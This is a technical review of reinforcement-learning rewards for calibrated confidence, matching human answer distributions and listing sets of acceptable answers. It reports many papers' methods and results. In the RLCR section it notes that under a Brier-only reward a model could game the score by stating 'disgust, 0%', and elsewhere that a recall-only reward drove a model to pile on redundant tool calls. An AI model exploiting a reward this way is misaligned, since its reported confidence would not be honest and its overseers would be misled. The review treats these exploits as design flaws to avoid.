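| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
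| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward did best on both models. Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, achieved most of the same gain for Gemma, but training had a larger advantage for Qwen. The logarithmic reward did slightly worse than temperature scaling on both models. Li and colleagues suggest that its heavy penalties for extreme mistakes make training unstable. The Brier score is a reasonable default, since it did better than the logarithmic reward here and about as well on the news forecasts.

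Their calibration errors are less informative because they are computed against majority labels. On a pair that splits people 60/40, a judge that states 60% is exactly right about the population. The calibration error would still be lower for a judge that states 100%, because it treats the majority's choice as certain, a problem the mean squared error does not have.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. It did worse than when trained on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. Both runs used reinforcement learning, so this supports the view that having more comparisons was an important part of reinforcement learning's earlier advantage over supervised learning.

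Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. When the two responses were swapped, untrained Qwen gave the same verdict only 50% of the time, while the version trained with the Brier reward did so 90% of the time. Part of this improvement must come from the data, which included every pair in both orders. Supervised training on data prepared the same way reached 83%.

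The tests on real people's votes are encouraging but narrower. On 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people, Gemma with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This measures only whether the model picked the majority's choice, not whether its probabilities matched the split of votes. In another test, people preferred the older of two Gemma versions in 43% of chatbot conversations, and the closest trained judge predicted 37%. A judge could come that close overall while misjudging many individual pairs, since errors in opposite directions cancel.

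### RLCR: an answer with a confidence

Stating a full distribution requires a short, fixed list of categories. For an open question the model can instead give one answer and state how likely it is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The reward is correctness minus a Brier loss:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

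where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence.

If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the best confidence to state is $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because this increases with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance. When answers about the balloon are scored against a fresh annotator's label, "joy, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for "awe, 30%" and 0.20 for "joy, 100%".

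Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a model could answer "disgust, 0%" and have no loss, since nobody sees disgust in the picture, while the honest "joy, 60%" would have an expected loss of 0.24. Adding the correctness term gives "joy, 60%" the higher expected reward. With a logarithmic loss, "disgust, 0%" would still do better, because it earns 0 while "joy, 60%" earns $0.60 - 0.67 = -0.07$. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any bounded proper scoring rule, given a large enough reward for correctness. A model that states probabilities for a fixed list of emotions cannot avoid the loss this way, because it cannot choose which emotion the program scores.

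They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They also left out the division by the standard deviation. On test questions with all the necessary paragraphs, RLCR was correct 62.1% of the time and a correctness-only reward 63.0%, with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.37. On maths problems, the accuracies were 72.7% and 72.9%, and the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26.

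The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34. On six other datasets, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. Training with the correctness-only reward raised it to 0.46, while training with RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is a clear improvement but still far from reliable.

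These questions have one right answer, so a confidence of 60% reflects missing information and could rise if the model had more. The 60% for the balloon describes disagreement among people, which would remain even if the model had complete information about the picture. The same reward can train either kind of statement, depending on whether the program checks answers against facts or against individual people's votes. With votes, though, "joy, 60%" doesn't show how the other 40% divides between awe and fear. Multi-Answer RLCR addresses this by having the model give several answers, each with its own confidence.

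## Rewarding how often each answer is sampled

Training a model to write "joy 60%, awe 30%, fear 10%" does not determine how often it names each emotion when asked for only one. To control those frequencies, the reward has to depend on the distribution of sampled answers, which can't be estimated from a single rollout.

### Stating a distribution without sampling from it

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to flip a biased coin. The prompt gave probabilities of 0.005 for heads and 0.995 for tails, but the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. When asked to name six kinds of distribution and their parameters, the model was right at least 90% of the time on five of them, so ignorance did not cause the error. A good sampler would answer "tails" nearly every time, so the problem was not a lack of variety either.

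The more common fault is giving one answer too often, as GPT-4o did in tests by Jang and colleagues. When they swapped the probabilities of two options, the answer it kept giving switched to the other option, so its answer did depend on the instruction. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, is not a practical fix. On some tasks the model's preference was so strong that a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

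Jang and colleagues also measured how the gap changes during the training of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from every training stage. The average total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 after initial training, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Extra training does not seem to cause the gap by itself. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, had a distance of 0.17, close to the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.54.

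Newer and larger models have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. It left one server almost unguarded, so an attacker who had watched its choices would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard that chose evenly. However, the strongest models could convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution. A developer who already knows the target distribution can therefore have an ordinary program make the draw. Training is more useful when the model has to judge the proportions itself, or when the category is a property of a longer response, such as its language.

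### Why a score for the whole group fails

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. Giving every rollout the same score, based on how closely the group's answer frequencies match the target, provides no training signal. Suppose ten rollouts for the balloon picture contain nine "joy" and one "awe". Their total variation distance from 60/30/10 is 0.3, so each rollout gets a reward of −0.3. The group's mean is also −0.3, so every advantage is zero. When Arabi and colleagues tried this for ten steps, the gradient was zero at every step. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the same loss of signal in maths training, but there it affects only groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, whereas here it affects every group.

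Arabi and colleagues also tested a fix in which they sampled 256 rollouts for a prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and compared the subgroups' scores. This produces a signal, but a coarse one, because all 64 rollouts in a subgroup get the same score regardless of their answers. It also changes the goal, because even a perfect sampler's subgroups differ from the target by chance, and the reward penalises that noise.

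In one of their examples, a common outcome has a probability of 90% and 64 rare ones share the other 10%. A model that always gives the common outcome has an expected distance of 0.100 from the target, while one that samples exactly from the target has an expected distance of 0.106. The reward therefore favours dropping the rare outcomes. In training, the repaired reward did not change the median distance, which stayed at 0.55.

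### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues instead give each rollout its own reward, which they derive from maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of the distance between two distributions. When any two answers count as either identical or different, with nothing in between, the squared MMD is

$$D(p, q) = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)^2$$

where $p_c$ is the target share of answer $c$ and $q_c$ is the policy's. To see how the distance responds to each answer, differentiate with respect to $q_c$ and reverse the sign:

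$$-\frac{\partial D}{\partial q_c} = 2(p_c - q_c)$$

This is positive for an answer that the model gives too rarely and negative for one that it gives too often. (The difference $q_c - p_c$ is called the witness function, because it shows where the two distributions differ.) The program doesn't know $q_c$, so it estimates it from the other rollouts in the group. If rollout $i$ gave answer $c_i$, and $\hat q_{-i}(c_i)$ is the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer, the witness advantage is

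$$A_i = 2\,\big(p_{c_i} - \hat q_{-i}(c_i)\big)$$

In the group of nine "joy" answers and one "awe", eight of the other nine rollouts match each joy rollout, a frequency of 0.89. Each joy rollout's witness advantage is therefore $2(0.6 - 0.89) = -0.58$. No other rollout answered awe, so the awe rollout gets $2(0.3 - 0) = +0.60$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean of −0.46, leaving about −0.12 for each joy rollout and +1.06 for the awe rollout.

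A majority label would have reinforced joy and discouraged awe in this group. The witness advantage does the opposite because joy is already too frequent. Once joy falls below 60%, its reward turns positive again, which keeps any one answer from replacing all the others.

Fear gets no signal because it was not sampled. If the policy were a softmax over three scores, the update would leave fear's score unchanged, since the centred advantages sum to zero. Fear's probability would rise slightly as joy's fell, but only in proportion to its current size, so a probability of 0.1% would stay close to 0.1%. When fear is sampled, the reward works as intended. In a group of eight joy answers, one awe and one fear, the centred advantages are −0.15 for each joy answer, +0.80 for awe and +0.40 for fear.

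The program only scores answers that have been sampled at least once, so counting the rollout being scored makes rare answers look more common than they are. In a group of ten, the frequency would always be at least 10%. The leave-one-out frequency avoids this by counting only the other nine rollouts.

Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update follows the gradient of the squared distance exactly, whatever the group size, until GRPO subtracts the mean. The mean introduces a small bias because each rollout also affects the rewards of the others that gave the same answer. This bias pushes the policy towards fewer answers, with a strength proportional to $1/G$ for a group of $G$. Their formula for the distribution that minimises the resulting objective gives these values for the balloon:

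| Group size | Leave-one-out (joy/awe/fear) | Rollout counts itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| 4 | 72.5/27.5/0 | 80/20/0 |
| 10 | 63/30/7 | 67/29/4 |
| 64 | 60.4/29.9/9.6 | 60.9/29.9/9.2 |

With groups of four, the size SHALA-LLM used for stated distributions, even perfect training would therefore remove fear from the sampled distribution. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64. They also did not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it can make stated probabilities overconfident, and here it would discard the size of the mismatch.

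### Results of training with the witness advantage

Even a perfect sampler's answers will differ from the target distribution by chance. With 100 answers for the balloon, the total variation distance from 60/30/10 would be about 0.05 on average, and with 500 it would be about 0.02. Excess total variation is the measured distance minus this average, so a perfect sampler scores about zero.

The first experiments used 80 distributions from five mathematical families, including coins and Poisson distributions, and took about one hour on one graphics processor. Training lowered the model's probability of heads on the biased coin from 0.678 to 0.041, which was still eight times too high. It removed 79% of the excess total variation on the training distributions outside the Zipf family, which has many rare outcomes, and 67% on new parameters for the same families. On five new families, it removed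 36%. The best method without training, which used the correct answer to choose the ideal temperature for each distribution, removed 19%.

The 36% is weak evidence that the model learned a general skill. In a side experiment with different prompts, training on a single distribution removed 33% of the error on the new families, while training on five families removed only 24%. Most of the single-distribution gain came from two families, one of which has a similar shape to the training distribution. The model got worse on two others.

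Another comparison tested whether the size of the reward matters or only its sign. The sign alone worked about as well except on the Zipf distributions, where its final median distance was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full witness advantage. In a group of 64 rollouts, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% gets a positive sign whenever only one rollout gives it, so training keeps making it more likely until its probability is around 1.1%. The full reward is only +0.002 when the outcome appears once and about −0.03 when it appears twice, which balances out near the right frequency.

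Arabi and colleagues then moved to tasks with at most six answers. They trained the same model on descriptions of urns containing coloured balls and on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with the target probabilities written in the prompt. They tested it on new questions, including questions from a third task that did not appear in training, about the books that different demographic groups prefer. The table shows median excess total variation.

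| Test | Untrained 1.5B model | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained 1.5B model | Error removed, over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 80–91% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 86–92% |
| Book preferences (unseen task) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 61–72% |
| Probabilities removed from the prompt | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 56–69% |

These are large gains, and the trained model also came closer to the targets than the untrained Llama model with five times as many parameters. However, training lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 2.1 percentage points. Its score on a test of following instructions did not clearly change.

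The first three rows test whether a model can follow proportions it has just read. Predicting how people will disagree is harder, and only the last row partly tests it. That row mixes opinion questions with urn questions, where the model can work out the proportions from the listed balls, so it doesn't show how well the model knew people's opinions.

### Is reinforcement learning needed?

When each answer is a single word, a program can read the model's probability for every answer directly and train the model with ordinary cross-entropy, a supervised loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target distribution. Arabi and colleagues tried this on their mathematical distributions. Cross-entropy fitted the training distributions better than the witness advantage did, with an excess distance of 0.05 against 0.10, and also did better on new parameters. It did slightly worse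 on new families, removing 31% of the error against 36% for the witness advantage.

The supervised model lost 10 points on MMLU and 23 on the instruction test, while the witness-trained model kept its scores. The setup favoured reinforcement learning, because the supervised run had no KL penalty to keep it near the original model and used a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that these choices explain part of the losses.

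*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) applied cross-entropy to American opinion questions without putting the survey results in the prompt. On new questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an average Wasserstein distance of 0.13 from the real results, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. This is more direct evidence of learning human proportions than the urn and survey results above. But models that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of their creative ability.

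Supervised training is awkward when a model reasons before it answers, or when the category describes a whole response, because many different texts then lead to the same category and summing all their probabilities is infeasible. Reinforcement learning is a better fit in these cases because it can count the categories in a group of rollouts instead.

### A reward for any distance

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, generalise the derivation to other distances. For any differentiable distance $D(p,q)$ between the target and the policy's distribution, their reward for answer $c$ is

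$$R_c = -\frac{\partial D(p, q)}{\partial q_c} + b$$

where $b$ is the same for every answer. To see why this works, consider a small change in the model's parameters that changes each probability by $dq_c$. The distance falls by $-\sum_c \frac{\partial D}{\partial q_c}\, dq_c$. If the rewards are held fixed during the update, the expected reward rises by $\sum_c R_c\, dq_c$. The two sums are equal, and $b$ drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. The program then recalculates the rewards from a new group, so they follow the policy as it moves.

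For KL divergence with the target first, only the term $-p_c \log q_c$ depends on $q_c$. Its derivative is $-p_c/q_c$. The reward is the negative of this derivative, $p_c/q_c$, minus 1 so that it is zero when the distributions match. The same steps give the other rewards in the table. The last two columns apply the rewards to the group of nine joy answers and one awe answer, using natural logarithms and frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1. Kulkarni and colleagues include the rollout being scored when they compute the frequency of its answer.

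| Distance | Reward | Joy | Awe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | $p_c - q_c$ | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| KL, target first | $p_c/q_c - 1$ | −0.33 | +2.00 |
| KL, model first | $\log p_c - \log q_c$ | −0.41 | +1.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_c + q_c}{2q_c}$ | −0.09 | +0.35 |

The model-first KL reward adds an entropy bonus of weight one to the logarithm of the annotators' share. The target-first reward divides the target share by the answer's frequency and subtracts a constant. Sinha and colleagues had earlier divided their rewards by the answer's frequency. With a uniform target, the squared-distance reward is the frequency term of GAPO, an earlier method for increasing variety.

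The choice of distance also affects whether a reward can use individual votes instead of proportions. The squared-distance and target-first KL rewards are linear in $p_c$, so a program could replace $p_c$ with 1 if a randomly drawn annotator chose answer $c$ and 0 otherwise, without changing the average reward. The other two rewards are nonlinear in $p_c$, so they need the actual proportions, and model-first KL also needs a minimum share for answers that nobody chose. Neither Arabi and colleagues nor Kulkarni and colleagues trained on individual votes, so the substitution remains a mathematical possibility.

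MaD-RL's formula for the advantage includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can erase the differences between the distances. If a group contains only two distinct answers and the distributional reward is the only one, the division preserves which answer has the higher reward but removes the size of the gap. For nine joy and one awe, awe has the higher reward under all four distances, so the advantages are always −0.33 for joy and +3 for awe. The distances can still give different answers the higher reward, because squared distance compares the differences $p_c - q_c$ while the other three compare the ratios $p_c/q_c$. Suppose the target for three answers is 50/10/40, and a group of ten contains eight of the first answer and two of the second. Squared distance then gives the second answer the higher reward, while the other three give it to the first.

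### Small groups and lost answers

A frequency from a small group is noisy, and a curved reward turns this noise into bias. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, work this out for a logarithm. If an answer has probability $q$ and the group has $K$ rollouts, the average logarithm of its observed frequency is too low by approximately

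$$\frac{1 - q}{2Kq}$$

With 16 rollouts, the error in the logarithm is 0.02 for an answer with a probability of 60%, 0.07 at 30% and 0.28 at 10%. A training method that uses this logarithm as its reward therefore has the largest errors for rare answers. The formula also does not cover answers that are absent from the rollouts, for which the logarithm is minus infinity.

MaD-RL avoids the infinity because it scores only answers that occur, but its rewards are still biased against rare ones. If the policy already matches the balloon's 60/30/10 split exactly, every reward should average zero. In groups of 16, however, the model-first KL reward averages −0.02 for joy, −0.08 for awe and −0.33 for fear, even before GRPO subtracts the mean. The target-first KL reward falls short of zero on average by exactly the probability that the answer is missing from the group, which is 19% for fear and less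 than 1% for joy and awe.

Mohri and colleagues prove that a program can estimate a reward without this bias, using the right counts, if the reward is a polynomial in the frequencies, as squared distance is. Using the leave-one-out frequency removes the bias for the witness advantage. For a logarithm, every estimate has some bias, but the best one's bias shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$ instead of $1/K$. A program can store the corrected values in a table and look them up during training with no extra computation.

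Better estimates don't help if an answer is never sampled. If awe's probability has fallen to 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no awe. The target-first KL reward should compensate by giving awe a reward of $0.3/0.01 - 1 = 29$ whenever it appears. But if awe appears in a group of 16, its measured frequency is at least 1/16, so the reward is at most 3.8.

Some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs lost answers in this way, and a category that should have been common ended up in less than 2% of responses. Once every rollout in a group gives the same answer, they all receive the same distributional reward, which cancels out. To reduce the risk, the researchers first used supervised training to teach the model to produce every category, which helped but did not prevent every loss. The same precaution would make sense for emotions, since a reward can't adjust how often a model outputs "fear" if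 the model never outputs it.

### MaD-RL on languages and categories

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the four distances on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the simplest task, the model had to name one item from a set of five, such as the five oceans. One target distribution was uniform. The other, which they call peaked, gave three of the items a probability of a third each and the other two zero. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target on new topics, calculated with natural logarithms. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.017 on the uniform target and 0.008 on the peaked one.

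| Training reward | Uniform, options listed | Peaked, options listed | Uniform, options not listed | Peaked, options not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.429 |
| KL, target first | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.311 |
| KL, model first | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.414 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.072 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.414 |

Target-first KL matched the proportions best in every column, and squared distance did worst. But when the prompt didn't list the options, the model trained with target-first KL on the peaked target gave an invalid answer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for Jensen-Shannon. Ranking by divergence alone would hide this difference, because the divergence is calculated only from valid answers.

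The other experiments combined the distributional reward with a reward for correctness. The model solved maths problems from GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level) in five human languages, or programming problems from CodeContests in five programming languages. Training for correctness alone concentrated the answers in Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. Every MaD-RL run with a uniform target ended with a more even mixture of languages than the best correctness-only run.

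The ranking changed here, and model-first KL gave the lowest median divergence in five of six combinations of dataset and target. The differences were clearest for the peaked target, which excluded English and Chinese from the maths answers and Python and C++ from the programs. For that target, model-first KL reached a median divergence of 0.006 on all three datasets, compared with 0.022 on GSM8K, 0.029 on MATH and 0.095 on CodeContests for squared distance.

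Kulkarni and colleagues could not identify why the ranking changed. The weight given to correctness affected the results about as much as the choice of distance did. The evidence that squared distance was usually the weakest is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one of the other three over the rest. It also doesn't establish how MaD-RL's version compares with the witness advantage, which also uses squared distance but leaves out both the self-count and the division.

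MaD-RL's median accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than that of correctness-only training. On MATH, it ranged from 38% to 45%, compared with 47% for correctness-only training. Part of this loss may come from using languages in which the model is weaker. The experiment cannot separate that effect from a loss of skill within each language, because the model chooses which problems to answer in which language. For a question such as how a picture feels, there may be no separate correctness score that could fall, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much performance would drop on subjective tasks.

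MaD-RL has not been tested on human disagreement. Its targets are fixed mixtures of languages and categories, and each experiment uses one target for every prompt. The maths and programming evaluations also combine the answers to all 200 test problems before measuring the mixture, so a model could score perfectly by always answering one problem in Hindi and another in French. Similarly, a model labelling 100 pictures would match a combined 60/30/10 split if it always said "joy" for 60, "awe" for 30 and "fear" for 10, while showing no disagreement about any picture. The formula allows a different target for each prompt, so MaD-RL could be tested on annotator distributions without new theory, using an evaluation that compares the model with people picture by picture.

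### Distributions derived from the reward itself

Some methods described as distribution matching use no target from people at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, introduce Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which calculates a target from the rewards of the sampled rollouts. Rollout $i$'s share of the target is

$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\alpha)}$$

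where $r_i$ is its reward and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO adds a penalty for the squared difference between these shares and the model's relative preferences among the same rollouts. (It measures those preferences by average probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage.)

Suppose the balloon has the hard label "joy" and four rollouts answer joy, joy, awe and fear. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, the target gives 73% to the two joy rollouts together and 13% each to awe and fear. Awe and fear get equal shares because the hard label gives them the same reward. A target derived from the reward can reproduce the annotators' proportions only if the reward already contains them, as it does when the reward is the logarithm of each answer's share of the annotators.

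This is acceptable for DMPO, which is meant to keep exploring different solutions to problems where some solutions are measurably better than others. On difficult optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, its solutions scored 43.9% for quality relative to a conventional solver, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These results show that matching a reward-derived distribution can help a model find better answers, but they do not show that it makes the model give each answer as often as people do.

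*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) develops a more general framework in which the target can come from the designer's objective. It describes training as a game between the policy and an auxiliary target distribution, and proves that the game's equilibrium solves the original training problem. Depending on the objective, the target can reward agreement among the model's own answers or variety among them. Rewarding agreement can be useful in maths, where an answer that many lines of reasoning reach is more likely to be right. With a 60% preference for "joy" on the balloon picture, the same objective would train the model to stop saying "awe".

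## Rewarding a set of acceptable answers

To score an answer set such as "joy, awe, fear", a program needs a list of acceptable answers. Suppose an emotion is acceptable for the balloon picture if some annotators chose it. Joy, awe and fear then count as right, and disgust, anger and sadness count as wrong.

The reward here applies to a list inside a single response. In set reinforcement learning, as *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes it, several separately sampled responses share one reward instead.

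### Recall, precision and covered mass

Let $P$ be the set of answers that the model lists and $A$ the set of acceptable ones. Four measures are common or useful:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|A|}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|}, \quad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \quad \text{covered mass} = \sum_{c \in P} p_c$$

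Recall is the share of acceptable answers that the model found, and precision is the share of its own answers that are acceptable. F1 is high only if both are. Covered mass is the share of annotators whose answer appears somewhere in the list. Here are three responses to the balloon picture:

| Answer set | Recall | Precision | F1 | Covered mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
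| joy, awe | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| joy, awe, fear, disgust, anger, sadness | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

Adding an answer can never lower recall or covered mass, so a reward that uses either one alone is highest for a model that lists everything. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows this in a different task, where a model chooses which software tools to run for a chemistry question. With a recall-only reward, the model made 18.3 tool calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and half of them were repeats. Recall reached 98% and precision fell to 20%. In 97% of cases, the model used up its allowance of calls without answering the question. Rewards that included precision kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the number needed.

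Recall, precision and F1 also ignore the proportions. A model that answers only "fear" gets the same three scores as one that answers only "joy", although six times as many people chose joy. The birthday party, which 98% of people call joy and 1% each call awe and fear, has the same acceptable set as the balloon, so the same list of three gets the highest F1. A cut-off of 5% of the votes would leave joy as the only acceptable answer for the party, but any cut-off is unreliable with small panels. If five annotators vote for joy and awe but not fear, the list "joy, awe, fear" has an F1 of 0.80 instead of 1, and the model loses reward for including a reading that one person in ten shares.

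Covered mass does use the proportions, and a program can estimate it from single votes. The program draws one annotator's label and gives a reward of 1 if that label is in the list. The average reward is the covered mass.

### Multi-Answer RLVR and RLCR

Puri and colleagues trained models to produce answer sets directly. In their first method, Multi-Answer RLVR, the prompt asks for exactly $K$ different answers after one stretch of reasoning. The reward counts how many are acceptable:

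$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in A]$$

Under this formula, "joy, joy, joy" would score 3 on the balloon picture. The program therefore sets the whole reward to zero if any two answers are the same.

When an item has one accepted label, the reward is 1 if the list contains that label. If the hard label is "joy", the lists "joy, awe" and "joy, disgust" earn the same reward, so the model doesn't learn that awe is the better second answer. If training instead samples a new annotator's label each time it visits the item, the expected reward is the covered mass, which is the share of annotators' labels that the list includes. This is 0.9 for "joy, awe" and 0.6 for "joy, disgust". The best list is then the $K$ most common answers.

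Their second method, Multi-Answer RLCR, extends the reward for one answer with a confidence. The model attaches a confidence $q_i$ to each answer, and the program subtracts the average Brier loss:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in A] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in A]\right)^2$$

For the balloon, with $K = 3$ and fresh labels, the list "joy 60%, awe 30%, fear 10%" has an expected reward of 0.82. Giving each emotion a confidence of one third lowers the reward to 0.78. Replacing "fear 10%" in the original list with "disgust 0%" lowers it to 0.75, because the model loses more from the missing answer than it saves in Brier loss. The confidences therefore supply the proportions that an ordinary answer set omits, and the model does not need a fixed list of categories. The model also earns a separate reward for following the required format. On questions with only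 one accepted answer, the model loses this reward if its confidences add up to more than 1.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with $K = 3$ on two datasets. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and accepts several diagnoses for each patient. HotPotQA-Modified has one accepted answer per question, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. The "correct" columns give scores for the whole list, and the "top answer" columns give the accuracy of one selected answer, which is the first if the model gives a list.

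| Method | DDXPlus, correct | DDXPlus, top answer | HotPotQA-Modified, correct | HotPotQA-Modified, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer training, three samples | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Single-answer training, one request for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Multi-Answer RLVR | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

On DDXPlus, most of the improvement in the list came from training rather than from asking for three answers. The top answer seems to be less accurate because of the list format, since the model trained on single answers also had a top-answer accuracy of 0.42 when asked for three. The new reward also does not encourage the model to put its best answer first, because "fear, awe, joy" gets the same reward as "joy, awe, fear". On HotPotQA-Modified, the lists improved and the top answer did not get worse.

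The scale of the "correct" scores is unclear. Puri and colleagues define this measure, which they call coverage, as the share of the three answers that are correct. But if 79% of all the diagnoses were correct and only 42% of those in first place were, the other two would have to be correct about 98% of the time. The scores may instead be the average number of correct answers per list. On either reading, the trained model's lists contain more correct answers, but the score doesn't measure recall, the share of accepted diagnoses that the model lists. One patient in their examples has nine accepted diagnoses. The model listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Only the last two are accepted, so two thirds of its answers were correct and its recall was 22%.

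Training the model to list three answers also increased variety across repeated samples. Ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses on average, while 30 samples from the single-answer model contained about four.

The confidence term cut the calibration error of the top answer from 0.16 to 0.01 on DDXPlus. It worked less well on HotPotQA-Modified, where the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. A model labelling pictures could make the same mistake if many people's answers fell outside its list.

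Requiring a fixed number of answers lowers precision on items where people agree. If everyone labels a picture "joy", a list of three has a precision of at most one third, because the model has to add two emotions that nobody chose. The balloon and the birthday party would also get lists of the same length. Adding confidences helps, since "joy 98%, awe 1%, fear 1%" shows that the last two are unlikely, while a bare list doesn't. Even on DDXPlus, where most patients have several accepted diagnoses, the share of correct answers in a separate test fell from 0.78 with two answers per list to 0.62 with five.

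### Recall for ambiguous questions, precision for clear ones

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) introduce IntentRL, which lets the model give up to five answers, each with an interpretation of the question. The reward is recall when the dataset has several accepted answers for a question and precision when it has only one. For the birthday party, where joy is the only accepted answer, "joy" would earn 1 and "joy, awe" would earn 0.5. For the balloon, which has three accepted emotions, "joy, awe" would earn 0.67, and any list that included all three would earn 1, whatever else it contained.

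The program pairs the model's answers with the accepted ones, using each answer at most once so that a reworded duplicate doesn't count twice. Two database queries match if they return the same results. For questions about a text, a pair's score is the word overlap between the two answers.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on two datasets. Abg-CoQA consists of conversations about a passage. Ambrosia consists of requests for database queries, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget can apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every accepted answer.

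| Method | Abg-CoQA, full coverage | Abg-CoQA, precision on clear questions | Ambrosia, full coverage | Ambrosia, precision on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Supervised training | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL without rebalanced data | 15.5% | 82.1% | 9.2% | 81.7% |

IntentRL found the most complete sets of answers on both datasets. On Abg-CoQA, however, the model still added extra answers to clear questions. It was rewarded for precision on those questions, but precision stayed at 41%, so more than half of the answers it listed were wrong.

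The last row helps to explain this. Only 11% of the Abg-CoQA training questions are ambiguous, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without that step, the model mostly gave single answers. They attribute this to a tendency of GRPO-style training to learn more from easy examples, but expected reward alone would also favour single answers. Suppose a model knows two plausible answers to each question but cannot tell which questions are ambiguous. On an ambiguous question, listing both earns 1 and listing one earns 0.5. On a clear question, listing both earns 0.5 and listing only the right one earns 1. If three quarters of the questions are ambiguous, always listing both averages 0.88 and always listing one averages 0.63. If 11% are ambiguous, the averages are 0.56 and 0.94. The mix of training questions therefore affects the length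 of the lists as much as the formula does, and someone training on emotions would also have to choose the mix of contested and clear pictures carefully.

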